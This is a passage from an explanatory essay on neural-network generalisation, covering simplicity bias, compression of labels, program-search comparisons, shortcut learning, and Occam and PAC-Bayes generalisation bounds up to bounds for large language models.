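Ebtekar and colleagues give a reason to be careful with the word "simple". For *any* distribution over functions, one can design a code that gives the likely functions short descriptions, so any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. The result for neural networks is not trivial in this way, because the Lempel-Ziv measure existed long before the experiment and was not built around the network. Still, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their complexity measures sometimes gave conflicting results about how regular a function was, and they left open which measure best captures the regularities of real tasks.

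### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks tend to compute simple functions and that trained networks predict simple targets well. They don't show that the bias towards simple functions causes the good predictions, because some other property of the network could be responsible. Testing this requires varying the bias, but in networks with the usual ReLU units, changing the distribution of the random weights barely affects it.

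Mingard and colleagues avoided the problem by using units with an S-shaped response (the tanh function). When the initial weights of a deep network of such units are spread widely enough, the network becomes *chaotic*: small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The preference for simple functions weakens as the spread increases. Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

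The networks predicted simple targets well with a spread of 1, but much worse with a spread of 8. With either spread, they did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the bad networks, with a spread of 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias is still too weak, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the preference for simplicity is slightly weaker, with each function's probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions at level K have a combined probability proportional to 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 110 together then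 turn up about a thousand times as often as those of complexity 10, which leaves the learner with far too many complicated ways of fitting its data.

Another of their experiments compared a preference for simple functions with a hard limit on complexity. They discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. The learner with no preference did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as they raised the limit. Raising the limit above the target's complexity made little difference to the strongly biased networks, because they rarely returned the extra functions. This is direct evidence, in a small system, that a preference for simple functions can let a learner generalise without the small hypothesis class that classical theory relies on.

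Mingard and colleagues also trained larger networks, with layers of 200 units, on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. A wider spread of weights again led to more mistakes on new images. They could not calculate the probabilities of individual functions for these tasks, so the simplicity explanation rests on the resemblance to the small case.

### Finding a network by guesswork

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from the parameter-function map and how much from gradient descent. One can find networks without gradient descent by redrawing all the weights at random until the network fits the training data, a procedure called "guess and check". In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) report that Chiang and colleagues did this in small-scale experiments in 2023, and that the resulting networks predicted new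 inputs as well as trained ones did.

Buzaglo and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose that the true labels come from some network, the *teacher*, and let p be the probability that randomly drawn weights give a function equivalent to the teacher's. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ (no longer the ridge penalty), the network that guess and check returns has a risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of training examples exceeds

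( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε.

The idea of the proof is that guess and check should find the teacher's function after about 1/p draws, unless it stops earlier at another function that fits. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions that does not depend on the training data. The classical result for finite classes then applies, and the number of examples it requires grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

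The theorem is useful only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues bound p by counting how many weights must match the teacher's. Take a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, in which each weight has one of 16 possible values, including zero, and a teacher with only two hidden units. A random network computes the same function as the teacher if two of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's two (200 incoming and 2 outgoing) and the other 998 have outgoing weights of zero. The 99,800 weights leading into those 998 units can have any of the possible values, since those units don't affect the output.

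So at most 1,200 of the 101,000 weights matter, and p is at least 16⁻¹²⁰⁰. For a risk below 10% with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 33,400 examples, while the standard bound for a class of all 16¹⁰¹⁰⁰⁰ settings requires about 2.8 million. Most of the large network's weights don't increase the number of examples the theorem requires, because the functions of narrow networks occupy so much of its parameter space. The same result implies that, for most training sets, only a small share of the weight settings that fit the data predict badly, and this share shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

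The theorem passes the coin-flip test because it assumes that a narrow teacher exists, which is almost never true of random labels. It does not show that real tasks have one. It also applies to guess and check rather than to training. Guess and check could take as many as 10¹⁴⁴⁵ draws in this example, so nobody could run it, and gradient descent may still find bad solutions even if they make up a small share of the total.

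### What gradient descent adds

The rival explanation concerns the path that training takes. Among the weight settings that fit the data, gradient descent often finds one with a small norm. Suppose again that the only training example has the label 1 and four features that all equal 1. If the four weights of a linear model start at zero, each step raises them all by the same amount, so training stops at the smallest-norm fit, with every weight at 1/4. In any linear model, each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore never gain a component that would increase the norm without changing the training predictions.

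Gradient descent also learns some components before others. In the kernel limit with plenty of data, the remaining error on a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time. At t = 0.05, the error is 0.7% of its starting value for a component with eigenvalue 100 and 95% for one with eigenvalue 1. For many kernels, the components with large eigenvalues are low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. If training stops early, the network has therefore learned mostly the smooth part of its target.

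Networks that stop training after the same number of steps do about equally well on new inputs whatever the size of the training set, as long as they have not yet fitted it perfectly. Simon and colleagues explain this using the similarity between stopping early and adding a ridge penalty. Early on, the short training time limits what the networks have learned, and the amount of data becomes the limit only later.

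Both explanations predict simple solutions, so we can't tell which is right just because a network finds one. To decide between them, we need to know whether gradient descent reaches each function roughly in proportion to its share of parameter space. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that it does, and Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption on their seven-input functions. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that functions at that level would fit the training data, and the result matched the main trends in what gradient descent found. They also cite a 2021 comparison, by some of the same researchers, that reached the same conclusion for many data sets and architectures.

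The experiment with chaotic networks is weaker evidence on this point than it appears, because changing the spread of the initial weights changes both how often random weights produce each function and where gradient descent begins. In the linear example above, weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 already fit the data, so training that starts from them leaves them unchanged, with a norm of 1 instead of 1/2.

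A function's share of parameter space also cannot be all that determines whether gradient descent finds it. Liu and colleagues got much worse predictions from plain gradient descent when they started it from weights that had memorised random labels. If gradient descent found functions in proportion to their share, the starting point would not have mattered.

Most plausibly, the parameter-function map accounts for much of the bias in small networks with ordinary starting weights, and gradient descent roughly preserves that bias. The results of guess and check are hard to explain otherwise. Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why networks do better than chance at all. They expect the optimiser to matter more for why some good networks beat others, and say it may introduce useful biases of its own.

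### More data, more complex functions

A preference for simple functions does not pick out the same function at every size of training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that minimises a total number of bits,

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per label when using the rule),

where N is the number of examples. Suppose that one rule takes 50 bits to describe and wastes half a bit on each label, while a better rule takes 2,050 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit. The short rule has the lower total up to 5,000 examples and the long one after that.

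They tested the idea on coloured images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The colour gave a crude but easy clue, the shape gave a better one, and small watermarks from a large set gave further information to a network that could memorise them. As the training set grew, the networks moved from simple clues to complex ones along the path the formula predicts. The images were partly artificial so that the researchers could control how useful and how complicated each clue was. The experiment shows that networks can behave like this kind of compressor, but not that they do so on ordinary data. It also leaves open whether the map or gradient descent is responsible.

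### From toy networks to large models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small systems. Counting functions works only when the same function turns up more than once, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with only seven inputs. For a larger convolutional network, they looked only at the labels that random weights gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and estimated the probability of each labelling. The more probable labellings again tended to be simpler, as measured by how many images lie close to a boundary between two labels. Guess and check is even harder to scale up. Two theorems have no upper limit on network size, but the one by Simon and colleagues applies to networks with a fixed kernel, and the one by Buzaglo and colleagues applies to untrained networks.

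In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied much larger models from OpenAI's CLIP family, which learn to match images with written descriptions. They altered the models in ways that should strengthen their preference for simple functions, such as replacing the sharp bend in each unit's activation function with a smoother curve, and measured how strongly the output responded to coarse and fine detail in the images. In one fine-tuned version, the strongest smoothing reduced the response to fine detail from 2.06 to 1.33 on their scale, while the response to coarse detail only fell from 3.28 to 3.22. In a larger version, the ratio of coarse to fine response also rose overall, but not at every step.

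Frequency in this experiment refers to how finely brightness varies across a picture, whereas the low-frequency bias of gradient descent concerns how quickly the network's output varies as the whole input changes. The two are related at best. An older measure of simplicity, based on how much the output changes along a path from one image to another, showed no consistent trend in the same models. So the experiment shows that one can adjust a bias of roughly this kind in a large model, but not how much of the model's success comes from that bias or whether the bias comes from the parameter-function map.

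These studies provide even less evidence about language models. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that much of the progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity, but none of their experiments involved a language model.

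## Do real problems have the structure that networks favour?

A learner that favours some functions over others succeeds only if its preference is strong enough and the targets of its tasks are among the functions it favours. Mingard and colleagues' small networks failed when the preference was too weak or the target too complex. One way to investigate whether real tasks have suitable targets is to measure how far the labels of real data sets can be compressed.

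### Compressing a list of labels

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) used trained networks to test whether real data have the structure that networks favour. Suppose we want to send the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to someone who already has the images. With ten equally common categories, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the uncompressed list takes about 166,000 bits.

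A trained network can shorten the message. It gives every category a probability for each image, and a method called arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to write the true label in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the network gave to that label. A label with p = 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with p = 0.01 costs 6.6. The network doesn't have to be right every time, since its mistakes only make the message longer. But the receiver needs the network too, so the full cost is

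Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + (bits to describe the network).

The second term is the difficulty, because a network with 1.6 million weights of 32 bits each takes over 50 million bits, about 300 times as many as the plain list. To get networks with shorter descriptions, Goldblum and colleagues let the weights move only along a few thousand random directions during training, which the receiver can regenerate, and rounded the distances moved coarsely. The program that rebuilds the network and decodes the labels took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. If the rounded distances take another 20,000 bits and the average label takes one bit (both figures are invented), the message has 90,000 bits, compared with 166,000 for the plain list.

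Goldblum and colleagues report that the labels compress substantially for CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and most of the tabular datasets they tried. They first gave every class in the tabular datasets the same number of examples, because imbalanced labels compress easily without any learning.

### Why random labels do not compress

Uniformly random labels almost never allow such savings. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k bits, and each produces at most one list of labels from the given images. With two categories and n images there are 2ⁿ possible lists, so programs that save at least s bits, and are therefore at most n − s bits long, can produce less than a fraction 2¹⁻ˢ of them. Fewer than one random list in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. The invented example's saving of 76,000 bits would have a probability below 10⁻²²⁸⁰⁰.

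From this count, Goldblum and colleagues derive a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If the labels are uniformly random over C categories, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

average of −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) ≥ log₂ C − ( K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c ) / n,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. If K(p) is much smaller than n, the classifier can hardly beat guessing, even on the examples used to train it. Zhang and colleagues' networks did memorise 50,000 random labels, but that is no counterexample, because their million or more weights had ample room for 166,000 bits. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one is about fitting the given labels and does not mention unseen inputs.

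Inputs are compressible as well. A standard file compressor reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 after random shuffling. Compressible inputs alone don't make a task learnable, since even real photographs can be given random labels.

### One kind of learner on many kinds of data

If real data sets share the structure that networks favour, a network designed for one field should do reasonably well in another. Goldblum and colleagues converted tabular data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images with one pixel for each feature, and trained a small convolutional network on them. Such a network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, which suits data in which neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring columns of a table need not be related, yet the network predicted well on new rows. They calculated from the network's compressed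 size that a preference for short descriptions could account for most of this success.

They also tested whether language models favour simple sequences of numbers. They generated the sequences from formulas that combined the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula in a fixed code. The probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned more probability to simple sequences than much smaller versions did.

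GPT-3 may have learned this preference from human text, so the researchers also generated ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s from an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The simplest strings again came up exponentially more often.

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
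|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, base | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

The gap between the untrained models and coin flips is less than half a point, although with 100,000 strings from each source it is statistically beyond doubt. A small average gap could still hide a strong preference for the very simplest strings. If one in 270 of the models' strings were constant, that would be enough to produce the gap, since coin flips almost never give 100 equal bits in a row. But training on text accounts for nearly all of the difference in the table, so these figures are much better evidence about trained language models than about the architecture.

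### What compression leaves open

Comparison with random labels is a weak test. Few people thought that the categories of real photographs were random, and a learner can do much better than chance while being a poor choice for the task. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot be sure their observations hold for all data sets. The public data sets they used may also be atypical, because people tend to publish data sets whose labels they expect to be predictable.

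Also, data that a network can compress isn't necessarily simple in every programming language. Adding a translator converts a short Python message into another language, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the data. That extra length hardly matters for a large data set, but for a few hundred labels it could be more than the compression removed.

The inference also works in only one direction. Labels that a network compresses have a short description, but there may be labels with a short description that no network trained in the usual way would compress. For instance, a short program can produce the first 100 binary digits of π, but they have nearly the maximum complexity by the repeating-block measure.

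### Short programs that training misses

In *LLM-ERM*, Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among tasks that take only a few lines of code. One is to report whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s in ten particular positions, without being told which ten. Another is to recognise prime numbers. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on 200 examples of each task, and it always reached 100% training accuracy.

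They compared it with a search for programs. They gave the language model GPT-5 100 of the examples, and it wrote short Python functions that might explain them, usually up to five. They used the other 100 examples to choose which function to keep. The table gives test accuracies for inputs of length 100.

| Task | Transformer | Program search |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten hidden positions | 50.3% | 100% |
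| Palindromes | 49.2% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets of two kinds | 51.4% | 80.1% |
| Primes, when all non-primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 58.8% | 100% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 49.8% | 50.1% |

The transformer got 90.3% on primes without the restriction on last digits, but a rule that checks only the last digit already gets about 80%. The lower score in the table, measured with the restriction, confirms that the network relied heavily on the last digit.

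More data didn't solve the problem. Singhal and colleagues trained another transformer, with 75.7 million weights, on up to 100,000 examples. It fitted them perfectly, but its accuracy on new inputs stayed near chance for the ten-position parity task and a parity task based on a cellular automaton, and remained weak for the restricted prime task.

Parity shows what makes such tasks hard for gradient descent. Choosing ten positions out of 100 gives about 17 trillion possible rules, and any two of them agree exactly half the time on random inputs. With labels y of +1 or −1, each training step averages some quantity over the examples, and only a term of the form y × B(x) depends on the target, where B depends on the input and the current weights. If B stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its average products with all 17 trillion rules add up to at most 1. For a typical target, the useful signal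 is therefore at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The random error in an average over 100,000 examples is about 0.003, more than ten thousand times as large.

Singhal and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for a simplified training method that adjusts one weight at a time and never reuses an example. In their experiments, they reused the same examples hundreds of times, so the theorem only roughly explains the failures.

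The program search used GPT-5, which is itself a neural network, so its results don't count against deep learning. GPT-5 had learned from human writing which programs people find worth writing, and this gave it a far better preference for these tasks than a new transformer gets from random weights. The last row of the table shows a failure on SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. SHA-256 is a short program, and an exhaustive search through programs in order of length would eventually reach it, but the examples give a faster search no hint of where to look. A summary of the work on the website dlfundamentals wrongly attributes the failure to the lack of any short program.

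### Images, tables and text

Parity and hashing are extreme cases. Teney, Jiang and colleagues found milder mismatches on ordinary data by changing the *activation function*, the curve that each unit applies to its total (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, 2025). The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and encourages smooth, simple functions. They adjusted the curve until newly initialised networks trained with it did well on examples held back from training.

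On four standard image collections, the adjusted curves hardly improved accuracy. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smoothed version already in common use. On 16 data tables, ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and adjusted curves closed the gap. In a table, a small change, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, while similar images usually have the same label. The tables also differed from one another, and fairly simple functions worked best on some.

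How the task is posed also matters. When networks had to output an image's category as a number instead of choosing among ten categories, ReLU did worse and the adjusted curves clearly helped, even though the images and the right answers were the same.

This is compatible with the success of Goldblum and colleagues' convolutional network on tables, because the two studies used different standards. Goldblum and colleagues showed that a network built for images does much better on tables than it could on random labels, while Teney and colleagues compared networks with the best available alternatives. A network's preference can suit a task well enough to beat chance by a wide margin even when a different preference would work better.

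Transformers raise the same issue, because people use them for text, images, sound and much else. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, adjusted the curves inside small transformers in a similar way. On tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, the adjusted networks learned two to three times as fast. These gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and many of the adjusted designs did worse on those tasks than a standard transformer. On children's stories, most designs improved the prediction of the next word or word-fragment by less than one percentage point, and gains on computer code were somewhat larger. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good design for language but far from one for arithmetic. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data.

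How strongly a model should prefer simple functions can differ even between uses of the same image model. In Chang and colleagues' experiments with CLIP models, a stronger preference was associated with better results on photographs from new sources but less resistance to tiny changes designed to fool the model.

Networks match real tasks partly because people chose designs that worked. Teney and colleagues (2025) suggest that researchers arrived at ReLU and its relatives by trial and error, largely on image tasks. Such selection needs little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 held-out examples are enough to compare 100 million models with a margin of 3.4 percentage points at 99% confidence. Researchers can thus use data to choose among models that favour different structures, provided that one of the models suits the task.

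### Simple features that are unreliable

A network's preference can suit its training data and still produce an unintended rule. Suppose that most training photographs of water birds show water in the background. The background is easier to recognise than the shape of a beak, and a network that relies on it does well on similar photographs but fails on a photograph of a duck on a lawn. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

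Teney and colleagues tested this in 2025 with images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, either part was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks used only the digit, and they scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training they again relied mainly on the digit.

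The compression theory of Marty and colleagues also predicts when a network will stop using a shortcut and adopt a better rule. If the better rule takes L more bits to describe but saves d bits on each label, the network should switch once it has more than L/d training examples. In the earlier case, this threshold was 5,000.

The better rule in that example could be the one people want, such as recognising a digit by its shape instead of its colour. But suppose a third rule also uses hidden watermarks that reveal where each picture came from, takes 10,000 more bits than the shape rule, and saves another 0.1 bits on each label. The learner should switch to it after 100,000 examples, and will then make mistakes on pictures from a new source. The preference for simplicity therefore protects the learner from the watermarks between 5,000 and 100,000 examples, but keeps it on the colour rule below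 5,000.

When Marty and colleagues varied the colour's reliability and the number of watermarks, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those of real networks. But the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change because it includes only rules that use separate features.

The agreement is impressive, but it depends on a particular definition of "simple". Marty and colleagues measured the description length of a rule by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative, then adding up the extra bits the networks used before they learned the rule. A simple feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory predicts well how such features compete, but it doesn't show that they would also be simple by a measure that doesn't depend on the network.

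### Is training a search for short programs?

In 2026, Furman made the bolder proposal that deep learning approximates a search for short programs. This would explain why similar methods work in so many fields, since a short program can express almost any kind of regularity. The proposal is consistent with both the preference for compressible functions in Valle Pérez and colleagues' small networks and the savings on real labels.

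The parity experiments do not fit well with the idea that training searches for short programs. A program of a few dozen characters solves the ten-position task, and 100,000 examples are more than enough to identify it, but the trained network is right only half the time. Plausibly, training only approximates the search and misses programs that it cannot approach in small improvements. If so, a program's length alone doesn't determine whether training will find it. Running time matters too. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, a transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each input, so it cannot carry out many short algorithms that take a large number of steps.

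Another objection is that if a general preference for simplicity fully explained how well networks handle new inputs, architecture and data augmentation should matter less than they do. Two good searches for the shortest program that fits the same data should return much the same program. Yet in Goldblum and colleagues' own results, GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 72.0% for a large image transformer. On ImageNet, which has many more training images, the transformer did better, by 81.1% to 69.8%.

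The researchers got most of the benefit of both GoogLeNet and the transformer by combining their outputs, with a penalty on using the transformer. The combination scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it scored three points lower than GoogLeNet alone. This supports their view that a flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle both small and large data sets, although they supplied the preference for GoogLeNet themselves.

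Data augmentation is weaker evidence against Furman. Flipping and cropping training images adds the information that such changes don't affect the category, and even a perfect search for short programs could benefit from that information. The differences between architectures are harder to reconcile with Furman's proposal. A defender can treat each architecture as a programming language in which different programs are short. In a convolutional network, for example, a program that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image is short. That makes the proposal compatible with the results, but much of the explanation then depends on the choice of language, and a language that suits photographs may be a poor one for parity.

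## What guarantee does a preference for simple functions give?

If a network fits its training data and the function it computes has a short description in a language fixed beforehand, learning theory limits how high the function's risk can be, whatever the target is. Researchers often call this result the *Occam bound*, after the maxim to prefer the simpler explanation. Its proof needs little more than Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far one fixed function's error on a sample is likely to be from its risk.

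### From one function to all of them

Let L(h) be the number of bits it takes to describe the function h in a language chosen before any data arrive. No description may be the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. A sequence of fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, begins with the description of h with probability 2^(−L(h)). The sequence can begin with at most one function's description, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 over all functions.

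Let m be the number of training examples and R̂(h) the training error of h. For a single function, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ] ≤ exp(−2mt²).

We want a total probability of failure of at most δ, and we can divide δ among the functions as we like. The Occam bound gives h the share δ × 2^(−L(h)). Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives each function its own margin, and the shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the language satisfies

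R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The bound holds for all functions at once, so it covers whichever one a learner returns, however it was found. Wilson gives the same proof with a prior probability P(h) in place of 2^(−L(h)).

A tighter bound applies to functions that make no training mistakes. A function with risk ε gets all m examples right with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). Setting this upper limit equal to the same share of δ gives a risk of at most (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, without the square root. The table shows both bounds for 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, at 95% confidence.

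| Length of the description | Margin added to the training error | Bound on the risk after no training mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 | above 1 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2.63 | above 1 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative, because no risk can exceed 1. With ten categories, random guessing has an error of 0.9, so the first version is informative only for descriptions under about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. The weights of a small image network take up over 50 million bits in their usual format.

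### Why coin flips do not refute it

The derivation assumes nothing about the target function, so the bound holds even if the labels are coin flips. Short functions then fit badly, because random labels can almost never be compressed. The chance that at least one function of up to 10,000 bits fits all the coin-flip labels of 50,000 different inputs is at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the domain is large, all these functions have a risk close to 1/2, so the bound implies that even the best of them probably gets at least about 24% of the training labels wrong.

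A learner can still fit the labels by listing them. With k equally likely labels, the list for m training examples takes m log₂ k bits. Because the list grows in proportion to the data, the margin is at least √(ln k / 2) however large m is. This minimum is 0.59 for two labels and 1.07 for ten, which is more than the error of blind guessing (0.5 and 0.9).

The bound is true in every language, but it is more useful in some than in others. The earlier arithmetic example compared the straight line f(x) = x with a contrived cubic. One language could describe each of the 361 straight lines in nine bits, and another could do the same for the 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x². With 1,000 examples, the margin for a nine-bit function is 0.07 in both languages. If the target is f(x) = x and all inputs are equally likely, the first language contains a nine-bit function with no training errors. In the second,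 every nine-bit function has a risk of at least 84%, and its training error will almost certainly be high too. The language has to be fixed before the data are seen, because otherwise one could give a one-bit name to whatever function fit them.

The uniform prior of the no-free-lunch theorems also corresponds to a language. With N possible inputs and two labels, each of the 2ᴺ functions has a description of N bits in that language, just enough to list its label for every input. The margin then falls below one half only if there are more than about 1.4 N examples, which is more than the number of possible inputs. Mingard and colleagues note that a uniform prior turns the bound into the textbook bound for finite classes, and that a learner gets a better guarantee if it can fit the data with a function that has a high prior probability.

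The 95% confidence calls for the same caution as a good test score. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, warns that a guarantee about samples in general does not imply that the particular function a learner returned probably has low risk.

### Structural risk minimisation

Dividing δ among functions is a special case of *structural risk minimisation*, a learning rule that Vladimir Vapnik proposed. The rule starts from a sequence of function classes, each with finite capacity, and gives each class a share of δ. Each class then has a margin that grows with its capacity. The learner returns the function with the lowest sum of training error and margin, using the margin of the first class in the sequence that contains the function. If each class contains just one function and its share of δ depends on the length of the function's description, we get the Occam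 bound.

In the oatmeal task, the first class could contain the eight rules that use at most one feature, and the second could contain all 256 functions. If δ is 0.05 and is split equally between the classes, the margins with 100 training examples are 0.170 and 0.215. The learner therefore leaves the first class only for a function that makes at least five fewer mistakes on those examples. If the true rule is "tasty exactly when hot and bright" and all kinds of bowl are equally likely, the best one-feature rule makes about 25 mistakes, so the learner will almost certainly move to the larger class. With 10,000 examples, an error rate half a percentage point lower would be enough to make it switch.

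Sterkenburg thinks this guarantee justifies trading fit against simplicity. A learner that uses a rich collection of functions can have such a guarantee only if it makes that trade. The argument doesn't depend on simple functions being true more often, or on simplicity being valuable for its own sake. But it supports learners that accept some training errors to get a simpler function, whereas large networks often fit their training data perfectly.

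### PAC-Bayes bounds

David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. They cover a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over functions and draws one from it to make predictions. The bounds limit the average risk under Q, and they replace L(h) ln 2 with the *KL divergence*,

KL(Q‖P) = average under Q of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

where P is a prior fixed before the data arrive. If Q always gives the same function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which leads back to the Occam bound apart from a small extra term.

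The gain comes from not having to specify a network exactly. Suppose a network has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings of its weights, all equally likely under the prior, and 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them fit the data about equally well. Naming one setting takes a million bits, which gives an empty bound. But if Q is uniform over the settings that fit, the divergence is only 10,000 ln 2, and the margin is about 0.26. The divergence depends on how rare the settings that fit are, not on how many weights there are. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem about drawing weights at random has a similar term, ln(1/p), where p is the probability of drawing a network equivalent to the true one.

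### Bounds for image networks

For a long time, bounds for practical networks were too loose to be informative. Wilson credits Dziugaite and Roy with an early success in 2017, when they obtained informative PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on handwritten digits. When the digits had noisy labels, the bounds were uninformative, as they should be. In 2018, Zhou and others obtained informative bounds at the scale of ImageNet by compressing trained networks.

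In 2022, Wilson and colleagues proved, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. This bound is in the range of real networks' errors: the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had a test error of 14.2% without regularisers. Even a network with no training mistakes would need a description shorter than 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, to get such a bound from the first version above. The version for perfect fits would allow about 12,000 bits.

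Researchers usually have to restrict how the weights move during training, as Goldblum and colleagues did, to get descriptions this short. Wilson replies to critics of this approach that the restricted networks often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones.

### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. First, their loss has no upper limit. The loss on a *token* (a word or word-fragment) is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it is measured in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Researchers cap this loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform random guessing. Second, the tokens in a document depend on one another, so they are not independent examples.

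*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for large language models, treating each whole document as one example. Because a modern language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents, the models had to be compressed extremely heavily. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) that the compressed versions of GPT-2 wrote ungrammatical text.

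Lotfi and colleagues used single tokens as examples instead, with an inequality that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. This gave them informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. They rounded each weight to between two and four bits (*quantisation*) and didn't otherwise change how the model was trained. At two bits per weight, the description takes 140 billion bits. The data set they used for the bound has 1.2 trillion tokens, so this is only about 0.12 bits per token.

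Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced the main square-root term with one proportional to the description length per token, much as the bound above improves for a perfect fit. They tested the resulting bound on the open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, but left out the largest because it did not quantise properly. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

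Finzi and colleagues estimate that, for a typical model with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, which is what a model would get by assigning equal probability to about seven tokens. The bound is therefore about 3.8 nats, which corresponds to about 45 tokens. It is informative because guessing uniformly over the entire vocabulary would give a loss of about 11 nats, but it is loose because the real gap between training and test loss tends to be extremely small when a model sees its data only once or a few times.

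Simplicity plays a smaller part in this result than it might seem. A code that uses three bits for every weight gives all quantised networks of the same size the same description length, so it doesn't favour any of them. The result is in effect the classical guarantee for a finite class, and it works because there are so many training tokens per weight. A badly trained model of the same size would have the same description length and differ only in its higher training loss. This method gives no useful guarantee for image networks with more weights than training examples.

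### A code that measures what a model has learned

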